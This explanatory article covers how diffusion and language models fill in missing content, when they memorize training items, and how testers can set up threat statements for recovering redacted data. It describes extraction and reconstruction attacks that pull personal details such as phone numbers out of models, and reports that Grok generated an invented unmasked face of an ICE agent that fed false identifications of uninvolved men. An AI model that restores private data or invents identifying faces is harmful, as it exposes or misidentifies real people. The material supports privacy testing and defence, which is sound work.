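# Can generative models restore redacted training material, and how to test for it

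## How generative models fill in missing content

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a large collection of images or text and then produces new images or text of the same kind. Many of these models can also fill in the missing part of an existing item, such as a hole in a photograph or a blacked-out name in a letter. The filled-in content is a restoration, whether or not it matches the original.

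Most restorations are plausible inventions. Some match the original because the model can infer the missing content from its surroundings. Others match because the training data included the complete item and the model memorized it, in which case the redaction hid less than it appeared to. A correct restoration looks the same either way, so a tester needs to understand how models fill in missing content before interpreting a match.

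### Training and sampling a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns one task, which is to remove noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the recipe that much later work follows. The training program takes a clean image x, picks a step number t at random, and draws an image ε of pure Gaussian noise (independent random values from a bell curve). It mixes the two:

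x' = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · ε

The number a_t falls from 1 at step 0, where there is no noise, to nearly 0 at the last step T. The network receives x' and t and predicts ε. The training program measures the squared difference between the prediction and the real ε, adjusts the network's weights to reduce it, and moves on to another image. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps. Under their schedule, the picture at step 500 has about 0.28 of its original strength and the noise about 0.96, so the picture is only faintly visible. By step 1,000, the picture's strength is under 0.01.

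Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the picture, because the formula gives either one from the other. If ε̂ is the predicted noise, the implied clean image is x̂ = (x' − √(1 − a_t) · ε̂) / √a_t. A network can handle a little noise using only the fact that neighboring pixels tend to be similar. When there is a lot of noise, it can do well only if its weights encode a lot about what pictures look like, such as where eyes sit in a face or what a street looks like behind a parked car.

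To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise at step T and works down to step 0. Each step subtracts part of the predicted noise and adds a small amount of fresh noise z:

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · (x_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − a_t) · ε̂) + σ_t · z

Here α_t is a_t divided by a_{t−1}, and σ_t sets how much fresh noise is added at each step (none at the final step). Removing all the noise at once works badly because, early on, many pictures are compatible with the same noisy image, and the best single prediction is close to their average. Small steps narrow the possibilities gradually. Because of the fresh noise, two runs of the same model usually produce different pictures.

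### Filling a hole in an image

Inpainting means filling a masked region so that it fits the visible rest. Developers can train a network specially for that, but an ordinary diffusion model can do it with no extra training. In Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues (2022), *RePaint*, the only thing that changes is the sampling loop:

1. Start from pure noise over the whole frame, hole and surroundings alike.
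2. Run one ordinary denoising step on the whole frame. This gives a candidate image for step t−1.
3. Take the real visible pixels and add noise to them, exactly as much as an image at step t−1 should carry.
4. Combine the two, with the visible area from the noised real pixels and the hole from the candidate.
5. Repeat from the second step until no noise is left.

*RePaint*'s own notation is a bit muddled about which pixels the mask marks. A later physics paper, *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026), applies the same loop to dead regions in a particle detector's readings and writes it more cleanly. If M is 1 at visible pixels and 0 in the hole, and y is the image with the hole in it, then

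x_{t−1} = M · (√a_{t−1} · y + √(1 − a_{t−1}) · ε) + (1 − M) · (the model's candidate)

The noise in the third step has to match because the network was trained only on images that each had a uniform noise level, so its training included none with clean pixels beside noisy ones.

This basic loop reinserts the real pixels at every step without regard to what the model has generated in the hole, so the two parts can fail to match. Lugmayr and colleagues show a dog whose missing region was filled with fur that had the right texture but didn't make sense as part of a dog. To fix this, they add noise to the combined image again, go back some steps, and denoise once more, which gives the model several chances to match the hole to its surroundings. They chose 250 steps, with jumps of ten steps and ten passes over each stretch.

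Nothing in the procedure steers the filled-in region toward the true content. In one test, Lugmayr and colleagues kept only the central 64 × 64 pixels of a 256 × 256 face, a sixteenth of the picture. Human judges compared the results with those of LaMa, an older type of inpainting network, and chose *RePaint* as the more realistic about three times in four. Yet LaMa's faces were closer to the originals on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look (0.342 against 0.435, where lower is closer). They reasonably conclude that LPIPS is a poor measure of inpainting quality when the hole is that large. But when the question is whether a model has restored a particular photograph, closeness to the original matters, and a realistic face is no evidence of it.

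A failed restoration might also reflect the sampling procedure rather than the model's weights. In *A Theoretical Justification for Image Inpainting using Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Rout, Parulekar and colleagues (2023) proved in a simplified linear setting that diffusion inpainting carries over to new masks without retraining. They also proved that *RePaint* has a bias that hampers recovery of the true image, and proposed a corrected version.

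### Blur, low resolution and the measurement equation

A hole is only one kind of damage. Researchers write all the kinds in one form, the measurement equation:

y = A(x) + n

Here x is the original, A is the process that damaged it, n is random noise and y is the damaged version. *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems* (Daras, Chung and colleagues, 2024) covers the common cases. For inpainting, A keeps some pixels and drops the others. For blur, A replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighborhood. JPEG compression fits the same form, although A is then nonlinear. A fast MRI scan fits too, but the missing values are frequencies instead of pixels.

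Low resolution is the clearest example of how information goes missing. Suppose A averages each 2 × 2 block of pixels into one, and a block in y has brightness 120. The original could have been four pixels of 120, two of 60 and two of 180, or any other four values with that average. *Coupled Data and Measurement Space Dynamics for Enhanced Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (2025) makes the general point that, without further constraints, infinitely many solutions may fit the same measurements. *Measurement-Constrained Sampling for Text-Prompted Blind Face Restoration* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that sharp faces with different expressions, hairstyles and accessories can degrade into blurry ones that look alike.

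The pasting trick doesn't work on a blurred image, because no pixel of y is a pixel of x. What the sampler can do is nudge. At each step it computes x̂, the clean image that the current noisy one implies, and applies the damage A to it. It then compares the result with y and shifts the next image in the direction that shrinks the gap. If μ is the point where the ordinary denoising step would have landed, the corrected point is

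μ − λ · ∇‖y − A(x̂)‖²

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which the mismatch grows fastest, and λ sets the strength of the nudge. This assumes that A is known, which is not the case for an old photograph. Li and colleagues handle this case by first making a rough restoration and then applying a known degradation to it.

Two things therefore shape the output, and Bayes' rule states how they combine. *Denoising Diffusion with Progressive Posterior Sampling* (2026) gives the standard form:

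p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) · p(x)

The left side is the posterior, the probability of each candidate original given the damaged version. The factor p(y | x) measures how well a candidate x fits y, and p(x) is the learned prior, meaning what the model has learned in training about which images are likely. In the 2 × 2 example, every candidate with the right average fits y perfectly, so only the prior distinguishes between them. Any other detail that y doesn't determine also comes from what the model learned in training, whether from thousands of similar pictures or from the original itself.

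A diffusion sampler returns approximately one random draw from the posterior. Older restoration networks work differently. Daras and colleagues explain that a network trained to minimize squared error tends toward the average of all the plausible originals, which is often blurry and may not itself be a plausible image. A posterior sample is sharp even when several originals are plausible, so sharpness no longer indicates confidence. Suppose three originals fit a blurred picture equally well and the prior weights them 70 to 20 to 10. Each run produces a sharp version of one of the three, and over many runs they appear in about those proportions. If nearly every run produces the same one, the model may have memorized it, or it may just have been easy to infer.

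### Missing text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Modern ones are "by and large" autoregressive, as Dieleman (2026) puts it in *Continuous diffusion language models*, meaning that they write one token at a time from left to right. Such a model splits the probability of a text into a chain:

p(x) = p(x¹) · p(x² | x¹) · p(x³ | x¹, x²) · …

Each factor is a prediction of the next token from those before it. This order matters for redacted text such as "Please call Dr ____ at the Leeds clinic before Friday." If the model simply continues the text up to the gap, it has only "Please call Dr" as context and can't use the mention of Leeds. The usual solution is to rearrange the input, putting the text before and after the gap first and the missing piece last, so that the model can use all the visible text. *DreamOn* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this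 as a cumbersome workaround that needs special prompting in training and use. The method still works, and code-completion models rely on it.

A diffusion language model fills in masked tokens anywhere in a text, using context on both sides. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained one from scratch, the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA. To add noise, the program draws a number t between 0 and 1 for each training text and gives each token probability t of being replaced by a mask symbol. The network predicts all the masked tokens at once, and only those predictions count toward the loss. Because t varies, the network trains on texts missing anything from one word to nearly everything.

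LLaDA generates text by starting with a mask at every position to be filled and predicting all the masked tokens. It then keeps some predictions and masks the rest again. When going from noise level t to a lower level s, it re-masks a fraction s/t of the predictions, and one common variant chooses those with the lowest confidence. With eight masks and four equal steps, two tokens become fixed at each step, and later predictions can build on them. The number of steps matters because tokens fixed in the same step are predicted independently of one another. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which LLaDA restored a masked email address exactly over several steps but produced a garbled one when it filled all the positions at once.

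These models are well suited to filling gaps, and *Dream 7B* (2025) describes infilling without any specialized training. However, the number of masks fixes how many tokens the answer has. When Wu and colleagues tested Dream-Coder-7B on filling in single missing lines of code, it succeeded 93.3% of the time with the correct number of masks, 24.9% with four and 55.5% with 64. Their fix adds two special tokens that let the model lengthen or shorten the gap as it goes. Nie and colleagues report that LLaDA's results hardly depend on the length setting, but that finding concerns answers written after a prompt, where end-of-text tokens can fill unused space. They can't do this in the middle of a sentence, so whoever lays out the masks for a redacted name has to guess its length or reveal it to the model.

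Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a diffusion language model that starts with a block of 256 random tokens instead of masks. At each step, the model keeps its high-confidence predictions and replaces the others with new random tokens, as *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026) explains. Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma by further training Gemma 4, an autoregressive model, so tests of what it memorized also have to cover Gemma 4's training data.

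### Memorization, extraction, reconstruction and membership

A memorized example is a training item that the model can reproduce exactly or almost exactly, beyond what general patterns explain. Any decent language model continues "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" correctly, for example, but this isn't evidence that it memorized a particular document. How often an item recurs in the training data strongly affects whether a model memorizes it.

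Extraction means getting a model to output a memorized example. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) prompted the image generator Stable Diffusion with the name "Ann Graham Lotz", and it returned a near copy of a photograph of her from its training set. They count an image x as extractable if some efficient procedure, without being given x, produces an image within a set distance of it. They measure distance as the root of the average squared pixel difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the distance for the Lotz photograph was 0.031. A prompt for a photograph of Barack Obama also produced a recognizable image of him, but the four nearest training images were all more than 0.3 away, so the picture did not count as memorized. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves out other harms, such as those a person might object to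 when a model can draw their face.

Text allows a stricter standard, since two strings either match or don't. Luo and colleagues adapt a definition from work on autoregressive models so that it covers any pattern of masks. A text is (n, p)-extractable under a given mask if the model, given the visible tokens, restores every masked token exactly at least once in n independent tries, with probability p or more. If a single try succeeds with probability q, the condition is

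1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p

A model that gets a phone number right in 1% of tries needs 69 tries for an even chance of producing it, so a single failed attempt is weak evidence that the model can't produce the number. The success rate also doesn't distinguish memory from easy guessing, because it is high for predictable content such as the days of the week.

In reconstruction from partial knowledge, someone who already has part of a training item tries to get the rest from the model. For example, they might have a letter with the phone number blacked out and try to recover the number. Nasr and colleagues rank this attack below extraction because the attacker starts with more and gains less, although the recovered part may be the only part anyone wanted to hide.

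Membership inference tests only whether a given item was in the training data. For example, a patient who has a copy of their own X-ray might want to know whether a hospital's image model was trained on it. The test gives a yes or no answer and doesn't restore any missing content, since the patient already has the complete X-ray.

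## What was withheld and what the model saw

A test begins with a written statement of what is missing, which item it is missing from, and how much of that item the model saw in training. Take a hospital letter with the patient's phone number blacked out. If a model fills in the right number, the explanation depends on the letter's history, and there are four possibilities:

- Full item seen: the model trained on the complete letter, and someone now holds a redacted copy.
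- Redacted version seen: the hospital removed the number before training, so the model only ever saw the letter with the gap.
- Item removed, traces left: the developer filtered the letter out, but other training documents still contain related information.
- Nothing seen: neither the letter nor anything that bears on the number was in the training data.

A correct restoration can come from four sources. The input may still hold evidence, such as the same number in a footer that the redactor overlooked. General regularities narrow the options, since landline numbers in Leeds begin with 0113. The model may have memorized the number. Or training may have combined hints from several documents, none of which states the number. The letter's history limits which sources are possible:

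| History | Evidence in the input | General regularities | Memory of the withheld content | Inference across documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full item seen | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible if other documents hold traces |
| Redacted version seen | Possible | Possible | No | Possible if other documents hold traces |
| Item removed, traces left | Possible | Possible | No | Possible |
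| Nothing seen | Possible | Possible | No | No |

A model trained on the redacted letter can memorize every word around the gap, but it can't learn the number from that letter. Whether the number was withheld from the model depends on all the training data, though, not just the letter. If an appointment reminder with the patient's name and full number stayed in the data, the model was trained on the number even though the letter was redacted.

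Developers can easily be wrong about what a model saw in training. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, ran Microsoft Presidio, a widely used open-source redaction tool, over medical and legal conversations before training on them. Presidio left nearly half of the location mentions in place and missed some street addresses and ZIP codes. A developer who believes that a model saw only redacted text should therefore search the training files for each withheld string.

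Outsiders usually can't check whether a model saw the withheld material in training. *From Small to Large* (2026) hid medical exam questions and asked models to reconstruct each one from its answer choices alone. It reports success on 26.8% of questions for Qwen 3.7 Plus and 25.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 9.3% for the weakest model. These success rates alone don't show whether the questions were in the training data or the answer choices were distinctive enough to give them away.

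### Evidence left in the input

How much a restoration owes to the visible input is easiest to see when the learned prior is poor. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance*, took a diffusion model trained on pictures of bedrooms and cut its sampling to three steps, so that on its own it produced only rough sketches of bedrooms. They then used it to restore human faces that had a large share of their pixels missing at random. Their method searches for the starting noise z whose output G(z), once damaged in the same way, comes closest to the damaged picture y:

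minimize over z: ‖A(G(z)) − y‖²

Early in the search, the picture had the straight edges and boxy shapes of a bedroom, but it gradually became a face close to the original. It scored 32.76 decibels on peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel accuracy on which higher is better. A standard method with a full 1,000-step model trained on faces scored 31.98. The face model did slightly better on LPIPS (0.14 against 0.17, where lower is closer), and the two methods search differently, so the comparison doesn't show that a weak prior is better. Still, the model trained on bedrooms restored faces that it can't have memorized.

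Jia and colleagues also prove a bound that explains when this works. They simplify the prior to a set of M candidate pictures, each with a weight. Let m be the number of visible values and δ the gap in misfit per visible value between the best-fitting candidate and the runner-up. The chance that the posterior picks anything other than the best-fitting candidate is then at most

C · M · e^(−δm)

where C limits how unequal the weights can be. The prior's weights affect only C, while the amount of visible data sits in the exponent. A 256 × 256 color picture with 70% of its pixels missing at random still has about 59,000 visible values. The same picture shrunk sixteenfold in each direction has 768. With a million candidates, a gap of 0.01 and C close to 1, the bound is about 10⁻²⁵⁰ in the first setting. In the other it is about 460, which is no limit at all on a probability.

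The shape of the hole also matters, because the middle of a solid block has no visible pixels nearby to constrain it. Jia and colleagues removed a box 60% as wide and 60% as high as a church picture, or only 36% of its area, and a three-step model trained on faces filled the hole with something face-like. The share of missing pixels is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence remains.

The input text can also contain clues to the answer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on a four-choice biology test, where blind guessing would score 25%. In a redacted letter, the clue might be an email address that contains the patient's surname or a black bar exactly as long as one of two possible names. Anything the system retrieves from the web or a file store also becomes part of the input, so a test of what the model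 itself learned has to run with those tools off.

A model can guess a redacted detail correctly from general regularities, without any clue about the particular person. Before any fine-tuning on the private data, the model that Furukawa and Oprea tested answered New York City or Los Angeles to nearly every prompt about where someone lived. They left both cities out of the scoring because correct guesses about their residents would otherwise have counted as successful reconstructions.

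### Inference from scattered traces

Filtering a document out of the training data doesn't remove all the related information. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could infer a fact that no training document states. In their main example, they gave five well-known cities, including Paris and Lagos, meaningless labels such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance or compass direction between each labeled city and various known ones. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometers from the labeled city, so no single statement placed the labeled city next to a familiar one. The researchers also added noise so that the distances wouldn't match figures the model had already memorized.

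The researchers repeated this with ten copies of the model, each trained on 25,225 examples, and then asked directly which city a label stood for. The models named the right one 56% of the time on average. They could also use the answer in other questions. When asked about typical food in the unknown city, with dishes from neighboring countries as the wrong options, they put 57% of their probability on the correct dish. The training examples contained no such questions, and the models answered without writing out any reasoning. An ordinary GPT-3.5 essentially failed when given up to 200 of the statements in its prompt, which suggests that the inference took place during fine-tuning and not when the models answered.

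The models did less well on other tasks. After training on individual coin flips, they had low accuracy in stating a coin's bias, although the probabilities they assigned were enough to tell a 70% coin from an 80% coin in 22 of 24 cases. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to infer withheld information in realistic settings, where traces of it are mixed with a lot of irrelevant text. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task they compared, so current models are more likely to exceed these results than to fall short of them.

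Later research has found more evidence of this ability, but also clear limits. Models fine-tuned to behave in a certain way can describe that behavior, which *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) classes as the same kind of inference. Combining two separately learned facts is harder. A model may know who a patient's doctor is and where that doctor works, yet fail when asked where the patient's doctor works. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes this as a persistent gap and cites evidence that models often retrieve the linking fact internally but don't use it. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested this with an artificial set of facts. A standard transformer, the usual design for language models, answered almost no two-step questions when the linking entity hadn't appeared in any two-step training example. These results apply to models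 that answer without writing out their steps. A model that writes them out can recall one fact and then the other, so a tester should try both ways.

*Deep Ignorance* provides the most direct evidence on filtering. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing text on hazardous biology. Their strictest filter discarded every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the initial training set. They tested the models on 1,076 questions, scoring each possible answer separately so that a model couldn't compare the options. The filtered models scored no better than chance. The same models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so they could use the information but hadn't learned it.

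Any traces the filter left were therefore not enough for models of that size. But O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred toward filtering too much, and a narrower filter would leave more behind. Whole-document filters also miss passages on a forbidden topic inside documents about something else. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed medical knowledge token by token, and found that this cut medical ability as much as document filtering did while reducing other abilities less. For their largest models, the filtering made training compute 7,000 times less efficient at producing medical ability.

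Whether a model can restore a personal detail depends largely on whether the remaining traces determine it. Distances to a dozen cities determine a location. A letter dated 12 May that mentions a patient who "turned 60 last week" narrows the date of birth to a few days. But a model can't work out a phone number from clues like these unless some document contains the number.

### False identification by AI unmasking

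The model still produces an answer when it has seen nothing relevant and the input leaves many possibilities open. On January 7, 2026, a masked agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. X users uploaded frames from a bystander's video and asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to remove the mask. Tuquero (2026) reported in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, published by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, that Grok complied and invented the covered part of the face.

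A name began to circulate with the picture. According to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026), people directed their anger at no fewer than two men who had that name but no connection to the shooting: the owner of a gun shop in Missouri and the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune. The shop owner told Tuquero that he had never been to Minnesota. Meta removed his personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal. Several news organizations identified the agent as a different man.

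NPR couldn't immediately establish where the name came from. Gizmodo reported that people appeared to be running the generated faces through facial recognition and getting false matches. If so, the false matches made the generated faces look accurate. Hany Farid, who studies digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that AI enhancement tends to invent facial details, and that the result can be clear but useless for identifying anyone.

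Outsiders can't check whether xAI's training data included photographs of the agent. But the video was only hours old, and no unmasked version of its frames existed for any model to memorize. Grok's output was one of many faces that would have fitted the visible part. A tester avoids mistaking a plausible face for a recovered one by scoring restorations only against an original that someone holds.

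### What the attacker knows and can query

The same model can leak a lot to one person and nothing to another, so the statement also has to describe the attacker. Furukawa and Oprea define six levels of knowledge, and in all of them the attacker has the target's name:

- the full record with the personal identifiers removed
- a summary of it in at most two sentences
- a few keywords, fewer than ten words in all
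- demographic details, such as age or profession
- only the subject area and format of the records
- nothing but the name

The attacker turns this knowledge into a prompt, typically a description of the person followed by an unfinished sentence such as "The date of birth of Person A is". The levels of knowledge between the redacted record and the bare name have no strict order. For example, a patient's age narrows down the date of birth in a way that a summary of symptoms doesn't.

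In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) mention that redacted records can get out through partial leaks or releases ordered by a court or regulator. They simulate the best-informed attacker by masking only the sensitive detail and showing the model all the text around it. They treat the result as an upper bound on what an attacker could recover. The bound is generous because the masks also reveal the length of the missing detail.

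Access to the model comes in three main levels. With outputs alone, the attacker sees only finished answers and may have to ask many times. With probabilities, the attacker can score a complete candidate by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, which can reveal a number that the model rarely produces. Scoring the whole candidate also helps find answers whose first tokens seem unlikely. In an example from Furukawa and Oprea, a date starting "12/1" at first looks more likely than one starting "12/3", but the complete date "12/31" is more likely than "12/11". Some services fall in between. The interface to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them only the 20 most likely next tokens and no way to score a candidate of their own under a different prompt.

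An attacker who has the weights can do all this without limits or logging, and can also change the model. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models by retraining them on 305 million tokens of the filtered subject matter, which took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. Inpainting an image with a loop like *RePaint*'s requires control over the sampler, which a service that returns only finished pictures doesn't give.

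The statement should also record whether the attacker has the model from before fine-tuning, because comparing the two versions helps isolate what the private data added. Furukawa and Oprea consider access to the exact base model unrealistic. That assumption seems too optimistic for a hospital that fine-tunes a model anyone can download.

### A threat statement for a hospital

Suppose a hospital trains on full records and later releases redacted ones. Its statement might read as follows, with invented figures:

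In March the hospital fine-tuned a downloadable language model on 40,000 complete discharge letters. In September it gave outside researchers 2,000 of those letters with names, dates of birth and phone numbers blacked out. The attacker is a recipient who holds a redacted letter and wants the patient's phone number. The attacker can send the hospital's chatbot unlimited prompts and see its answers, but not its probabilities or weights, and also has the original downloadable model. A restoration counts as correct only if every digit matches.

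The model was trained on the full letters, so it could reproduce the numbers from memory. The numbers could also come from the other sources, and the hospital can check for some of these before querying the model. It can search the redacted letters for numbers the redactor missed, and search the training files for other documents that contain the same numbers. Since repetition affects memorization, the hospital should also count how many training letters contain each patient's number.

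The statement should list two variations separately. A recipient may recognize a patient from a news report and add the name to the prompt, which brings the attack closer to the redacted-record setting of Furukawa and Oprea. A contractor who runs the chatbot may also have the model's weights, in which case the hospital's result doesn't cover the contractor if it tests only through the chat window.

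If the hospital had redacted the letters before training, the model could not have memorized the phone numbers from them, and the main question would be whether the redaction was complete. The hospital will also have written letters since March. It can redact the ones for patients with no earlier records in the same way and run the same prompts, knowing that the model never saw those phone numbers.

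## Which training examples models memorize

A model that trained on complete items could in principle restore any of them from memory, but most models memorize only a small share. Two testers can therefore get very different recovery rates from the same model if they pick different items. To choose well, a tester needs to know why models copy training items and which ones they copy most.

### The ideal denoiser

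Minimizing squared error pushes a denoiser's output toward the average of the possible clean images, each weighted by its probability given the noisy image (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023, *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*).

During training, the only candidates are the training images x_1 to x_n. The training program made the noisy image x' by scaling one of them by √a_t and adding Gaussian noise of variance 1 − a_t. A candidate is therefore more probable the closer its scaled version lies to x', and the ideal prediction is

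x̂ = w_1 · x_1 + w_2 · x_2 + … + w_n · x_n

with weights

w_i = exp(−d_i² / (2(1 − a_t))) / Σ_j exp(−d_j² / (2(1 − a_t)))

Here d_i is the distance between x' and √a_t · x_i, and the sum in the denominator runs over all n images. An image that occurs nine times in the training set has nine terms, so it gets nine times the weight.

At high noise, the weights are nearly equal and the prediction is close to the average of the whole training set. As the noise shrinks, the nearest image gets almost all the weight, so a sampler that uses this denoiser ends on a training image. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* that this is inevitable unless the number of training images grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

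A training set of ten four-pixel images might contain nine copies of A = (1, 0, 1, 1) and one of B = (1, 0, 0, 1), which differ only in the third pixel. At a_t = 0.01, almost everything is noise, and the ideal prediction for the third pixel is about 0.9, the average over the training set. At a_t = 0.9, the prediction depends on what the sampler has produced so far. If the noisy third pixel is at 0.95, A gets more than 99% of the weight. If it is at 0, A gets only 9% despite its nine copies, and the prediction is close to B. After the remaining steps, the output is exactly A or exactly B.

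If we hide the last two pixels and leave the first two, (1, 0), visible, both images match the visible pixels, and only the number of copies distinguishes them. A fully memorizing model fills in A's pixels, (1, 1), nine times in ten and B's pixels, (0, 1), once in ten.

The model then gets the image (1, 0, 0, 0), which wasn't in the training set, with the same two pixels hidden. The visible pixels are the same as before, so the model again fills in (1, 1) nine times in ten and (0, 1) otherwise. It is as consistent as it was on A, but it never produces the correct (0, 0).

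Consistent answers can therefore come from memory of a different item. For example, if hundreds of form letters share a layout and most give the clinic's main phone number, a model that memorized them may put that number into every gap, including one that hides a patient's own number. Conversely, image B is in the training set, but a single try restores it only 10% of the time, because a more common image looks the same outside the hole. Over ten tries, the chance of restoring it at least once is 65%.

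### Why most models stop short of the ideal

Trained models usually differ a lot from this formula. In *Beyond MMSE*, Vert, Meanti and colleagues (2026) searched for the most probable clean image behind a noisy one. The search ended on realistic pictures when they used exact formulas for a distribution concentrated around the training images, but it drifted to cartoon-like pictures with flat colors and exaggerated edges when they used ordinary trained models. The cartoon effect disappeared when they trained a model until it memorized its training set.

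The difference arises partly because neural networks learn smooth functions more easily than abrupt ones. At low noise, the ideal denoiser is abrupt. In the four-pixel example, a small change in the third pixel flips its prediction from B to A. A smoother function blends neighboring images instead, and networks trained on different samples of the population learn much the same smooth function.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained pairs of networks on photographs of faces, after removing duplicates and making sure the two training sets had no images in common. They then generated images from both networks, starting from the same noise. With 1 to 100 training images, each network reproduced its own training faces. With 1,000, the outputs resembled training faces but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical new faces that didn't resemble the closest images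 in either set. Two models can therefore produce nearly the same restoration even though neither was trained on the original.

Training time matters because the network learns the abrupt part of the function last. Bonnaire and colleagues trained networks of 4 million parameters on between 128 and 32,768 small grayscale images of faces. Image quality leveled off after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the set. Copies began to appear only after about 300 steps per training image, or about 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and 3 million for 10,000. A developer who stops between those two points gets good images and little copying, and a larger training set widens the gap. The delay remained when every step used the whole training set, so it doesn't come simply from the network processing each image less often.

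The figure of 300 isn't a rule of thumb for other models, because wider networks memorized sooner, and Adam, the training algorithm most developers use, needed far fewer steps than the plain one in these experiments. A network with too few parameters for its training set also can't represent the ideal denoiser, however long it trains. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 890 million parameters for 160 million training images, or fewer than six per image, so it can't store most of the images in any detail.

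Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, measured the same transition on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 tiny color pictures of animals and vehicles. They trained small diffusion models on different numbers of these pictures, drew 500 samples from each model and counted the near copies:

| Training images | Training steps | Near copies among 500 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 483 |
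| 200 | 100,000 | 401 and 394 (two runs) |
| 500 | 100,000 | 103 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 2 and 6 (two runs) |
| 1,000 | 300,000 | 24 |
| 2,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 100,000 | 0 |

Fine-tuning often recreates the conditions for memorization because it can involve many training steps on a small dataset. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis, found that when Stable Diffusion 2.1 was fine-tuned, the similarity between generated images and their nearest training images doubled between step 8,192 and step 262,144. Many developers fine-tune by adding small adapter matrices to a frozen model. According to the research review in *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026), memorization increases with the rank, and therefore the capacity, of these matrices.

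### Why some items are copied anyway

These results describe typical images, but a model that doesn't reproduce most of its training set can still reproduce a few items exactly, and which ones it reproduces is not entirely random. Majhi and Bagchi's two runs on the same 200 pictures copied 128 and 130 of them. If each run had copied pictures at random, about 83 would have been copied in both, but 109 were.

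Duplication is the best-established cause of memorization. Each extra copy adds another term to the training error, so fitting a repeated image exactly reduces the error more. Outliers are also at risk. In the ideal formula, an image far from all the others gets nearly all the weight once the noisy picture comes near it, even at noise levels where ordinary images still blend together. A sampler that starts from pure noise may rarely come near an outlier, but in a restoration test, the visible part of the image can lead it there directly.

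A caption can have a similar effect. If a caption belongs to only one training image, the ideal denoiser for that caption has only one candidate, however large the full training set is. Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, traced how a copy then forms. Stable Diffusion makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference:

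x̂ = x̂_without + g · (x̂_with − x̂_without)

In their experiments, g was 7.5. At the first step, the input is pure noise, so the prediction without the prompt is close to the average of the training images. For a memorized caption, the prediction with the prompt is already close to the training image, so the formula pushes the picture strongly toward that image. The next step starts from the altered picture, so even the prediction without the prompt begins to move toward the training image. If both predictions end up close enough to it, the output is a copy.

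Their proofs assume ideal predictions, so they explain how a copy forms but not why most training images are not copied. Even known memorized examples are not always reproduced. Kim and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate 20 images for each of 446 prompts from an earlier collection of memorized examples, and only 135 of the prompts produced a near copy of the paired training image.

### The 2023 extraction results

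The best-known counts come from Nasr and colleagues, who tested models from 2022. For Stable Diffusion, they took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images and generated 500 images for each, or 175 million in all. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical to each other, they treated the repeated image as a likely copy and compared it with the training images.

"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" reports 94 images extracted by the distance criterion. The researchers also inspected the 1,000 most likely candidates by eye and found "a further 13". They give the total as 109, although 94 and 13 make 107. They tried captions of duplicated images because those were the most likely to work, and either total is about 3 in 10,000 of the captions tried. They found few copies of images with fewer than 100 near-duplicates, but their search mostly left out such images.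 Of the extracted images, 58% were photographs with a recognizable person as the main subject.

Nasr and colleagues tried only the 1,000 most duplicated prompts on Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, and identified 23 memorized images. That rate is more than 70 times Stable Diffusion's, but the comparison is uneven because Stable Diffusion was tested on its top 350,000 prompts, which are less heavily duplicated on average than a top 1,000.

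Nasr and colleagues also tested whether models memorize outliers. They measured how unusual each training image was by its average distance from its 1,000 nearest neighbors in CLIP, a network that places similar pictures close together. They extracted three of Imagen's 500 most unusual images, each of which occurred only once in the training set, and none of Stable Diffusion's 10,000 most unusual. They attribute the difference to Imagen's greater capacity, longer training and smaller training set. The experiment can't separate these causes, but it shows that a model may still memorize images after its developer removes every duplicate.

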